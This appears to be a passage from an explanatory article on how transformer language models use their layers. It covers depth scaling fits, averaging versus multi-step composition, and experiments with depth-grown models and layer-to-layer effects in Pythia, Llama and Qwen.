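Researchers measured the angle by which each layer turned the residual stream, using 2 million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers all turned it by similar small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the average angle was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The extra layers therefore don't seem to each add a higher level of abstraction.

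The researchers then fitted a formula to 203 measurements from the Chinchilla models, a family of language models of many sizes from 2022:

loss = a / d^0.98 + b / L^1.2 + c / D^0.30 + E

Here d is the width, L the number of layers, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that no model can remove. The constants a, b and c set the size of each term. The fitted exponent for depth is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3, so it is compatible with 1. If the exponent is exactly 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

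Averaging would produce this exponent. If each layer supplies 1/L of the required change, with an independent error of similar relative size, the errors partly cancel and the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L. Near the best possible prediction, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

The researchers checked this with small networks without attention, in which students with 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate 128-layer teachers. When every teacher layer had different random weights, the exponent was close to 1. When all the teacher's layers were identical, which creates a smooth path, the exponent rose to 3 once training had converged. Before convergence, a smooth path also gave an exponent of about 1, so an exponent near 1 isn't enough to show that layers are averaging. In the language models, however, neighbouring layers changed the residual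 stream in largely unrelated directions, which doesn't fit a smooth path well.

The formula also implies that, with exponents close to 1, the best number of layers for a given number of parameters grows in proportion to the width. Tripling the width would triple the best depth, whereas under the fit by Levine and colleagues it would add only about 20 layers. The two fits come from different models and describe different aspects of performance. Liu and colleagues did not derive theirs from first principles, and they left out 40 measurements with the highest loss, mostly from early in training, because these didn't follow the same law.

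The result is still consistent with some composition. In Pythia-12B, one group of layers appears to gather information about the Space Needle, and a later group uses it to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Extra layers could enlarge both groups and make each more accurate without adding another step. The model would then have many more possible combinations of heads, but most would repeat the same steps.

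### Text may rarely need long chains

One explanation for these results is that a long chain of steps seldom improves predictions of ordinary text. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the number of steps is known. They trained transformers on artificial sentences generated by a grammar with several levels, from the overall structure down to individual tokens. The best prediction method works up through the levels and then back down, which takes seven steps for a grammar with four levels.

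When the transformers had more than seven layers, they went through the same sequence of internal representations, but over more layers. Csordás and colleagues found a similar match between layers in the Qwen models. A model can therefore spread out the same work simply because the data require nothing further. But natural text also contains calculations and arguments that would benefit from more steps, and the experiment doesn't show how many steps these take or how often they occur.

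What a model is trained to predict may also affect how it uses its layers. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic questions and answers. Unlike the large pretrained models, all of these used later layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models had to predict only the answers, perhaps because they no longer used capacity to guess the next question. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, accuracy was 48 per cent when the models predicted only the answers and 41 per cent when they also predicted the questions. The evidence about depth comes from only four examples, inspected by hand.

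Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of data had a much smaller effect. Its late layers became more important only for the last one or two tokens before the answer, which the researchers considered a superficial change. However, a model could work through a chain at those tokens, just before answering, and the effects in the family-relations study also appeared at the last token.

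### Training may fail to find them

A model might also benefit from longer chains that ordinary training doesn't discover. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested whether a different training procedure changes how a model uses its layers. They started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted four layers in the middle, copied from existing ones, until the model reached full depth. They compared two versions, MIDAS and LIDAS, which copy slightly different layers. A third method, LN-Scaling, trains all layers from the start but reduces the growth of the residual stream to make late layers more useful.

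The table shows the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The basic reasoning tasks are artificial exercises such as tracking the values of variables.

| Training | Maths word problems | Basic reasoning tasks | Depth score compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.8% | 34.8% | – |
| LN-Scaling | 11.0% | 44.4% | lower |
| MIDAS | 16.1% | 40.9% | higher |
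| LIDAS | 18.6% | 47.3% | higher |

All four models predicted ordinary text about equally well. On a variable-tracking task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The architecture and the data were the same, so neither makes weak use of late layers inevitable.

Whether using more depth caused the better reasoning is less certain. LN-Scaling lowered the depth score but raised accuracy on the basic reasoning tasks by almost 10 percentage points. At 360 million parameters, models trained with MIDAS did slightly worse on these tasks than models trained the ordinary way, until both were trained further on mathematics.

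The grown models were also more robust to swapping whole blocks of layers. This suggests that their middle blocks do similar work, as in a looped transformer. The models may benefit from repeating a useful step more often, which doesn't require new kinds of composition between different heads.

### The measurements may miss them

Long chains could also exist in large models without showing up in averages. In another test, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer, without letting the change spread through the rest of the model. In a few pairs of layers, the earlier layer had a strong direct effect on the later one, and the two were not always close together. Some of these effects crossed from one token to later ones, as in an induction head.

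Measuring whole layers may miss further connections. An induction circuit can depend on a single connection between two heads. Because each layer of a large model contains many heads and an MLP, removing that connection may barely change the later layer's total output, even if it is essential for a particular prediction. Taking the largest effect over all positions helps only if the prompts include a case that uses the circuit, and ten word problems cover few such cases.

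Average loss is even less sensitive to rare circuits. If one token in 10,000 requires a particular chain, and the chain reduces the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.0005 nats. Such a change would not show up in the fit by Liu and colleagues, though the ability might matter a great deal to someone who needs it.

The pattern also varies between models. Csordás and colleagues found that the early layers of Qwen 3 32B, unlike those of the Llama models, hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens at around layer 40, largely in a single layer that drew on many earlier ones. As in the Llama models, its late layers had little effect on future tokens. The researchers caution that their conclusions may not hold for other model families, and they do not explain how models solve multi-step problems without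 using more depth for them.
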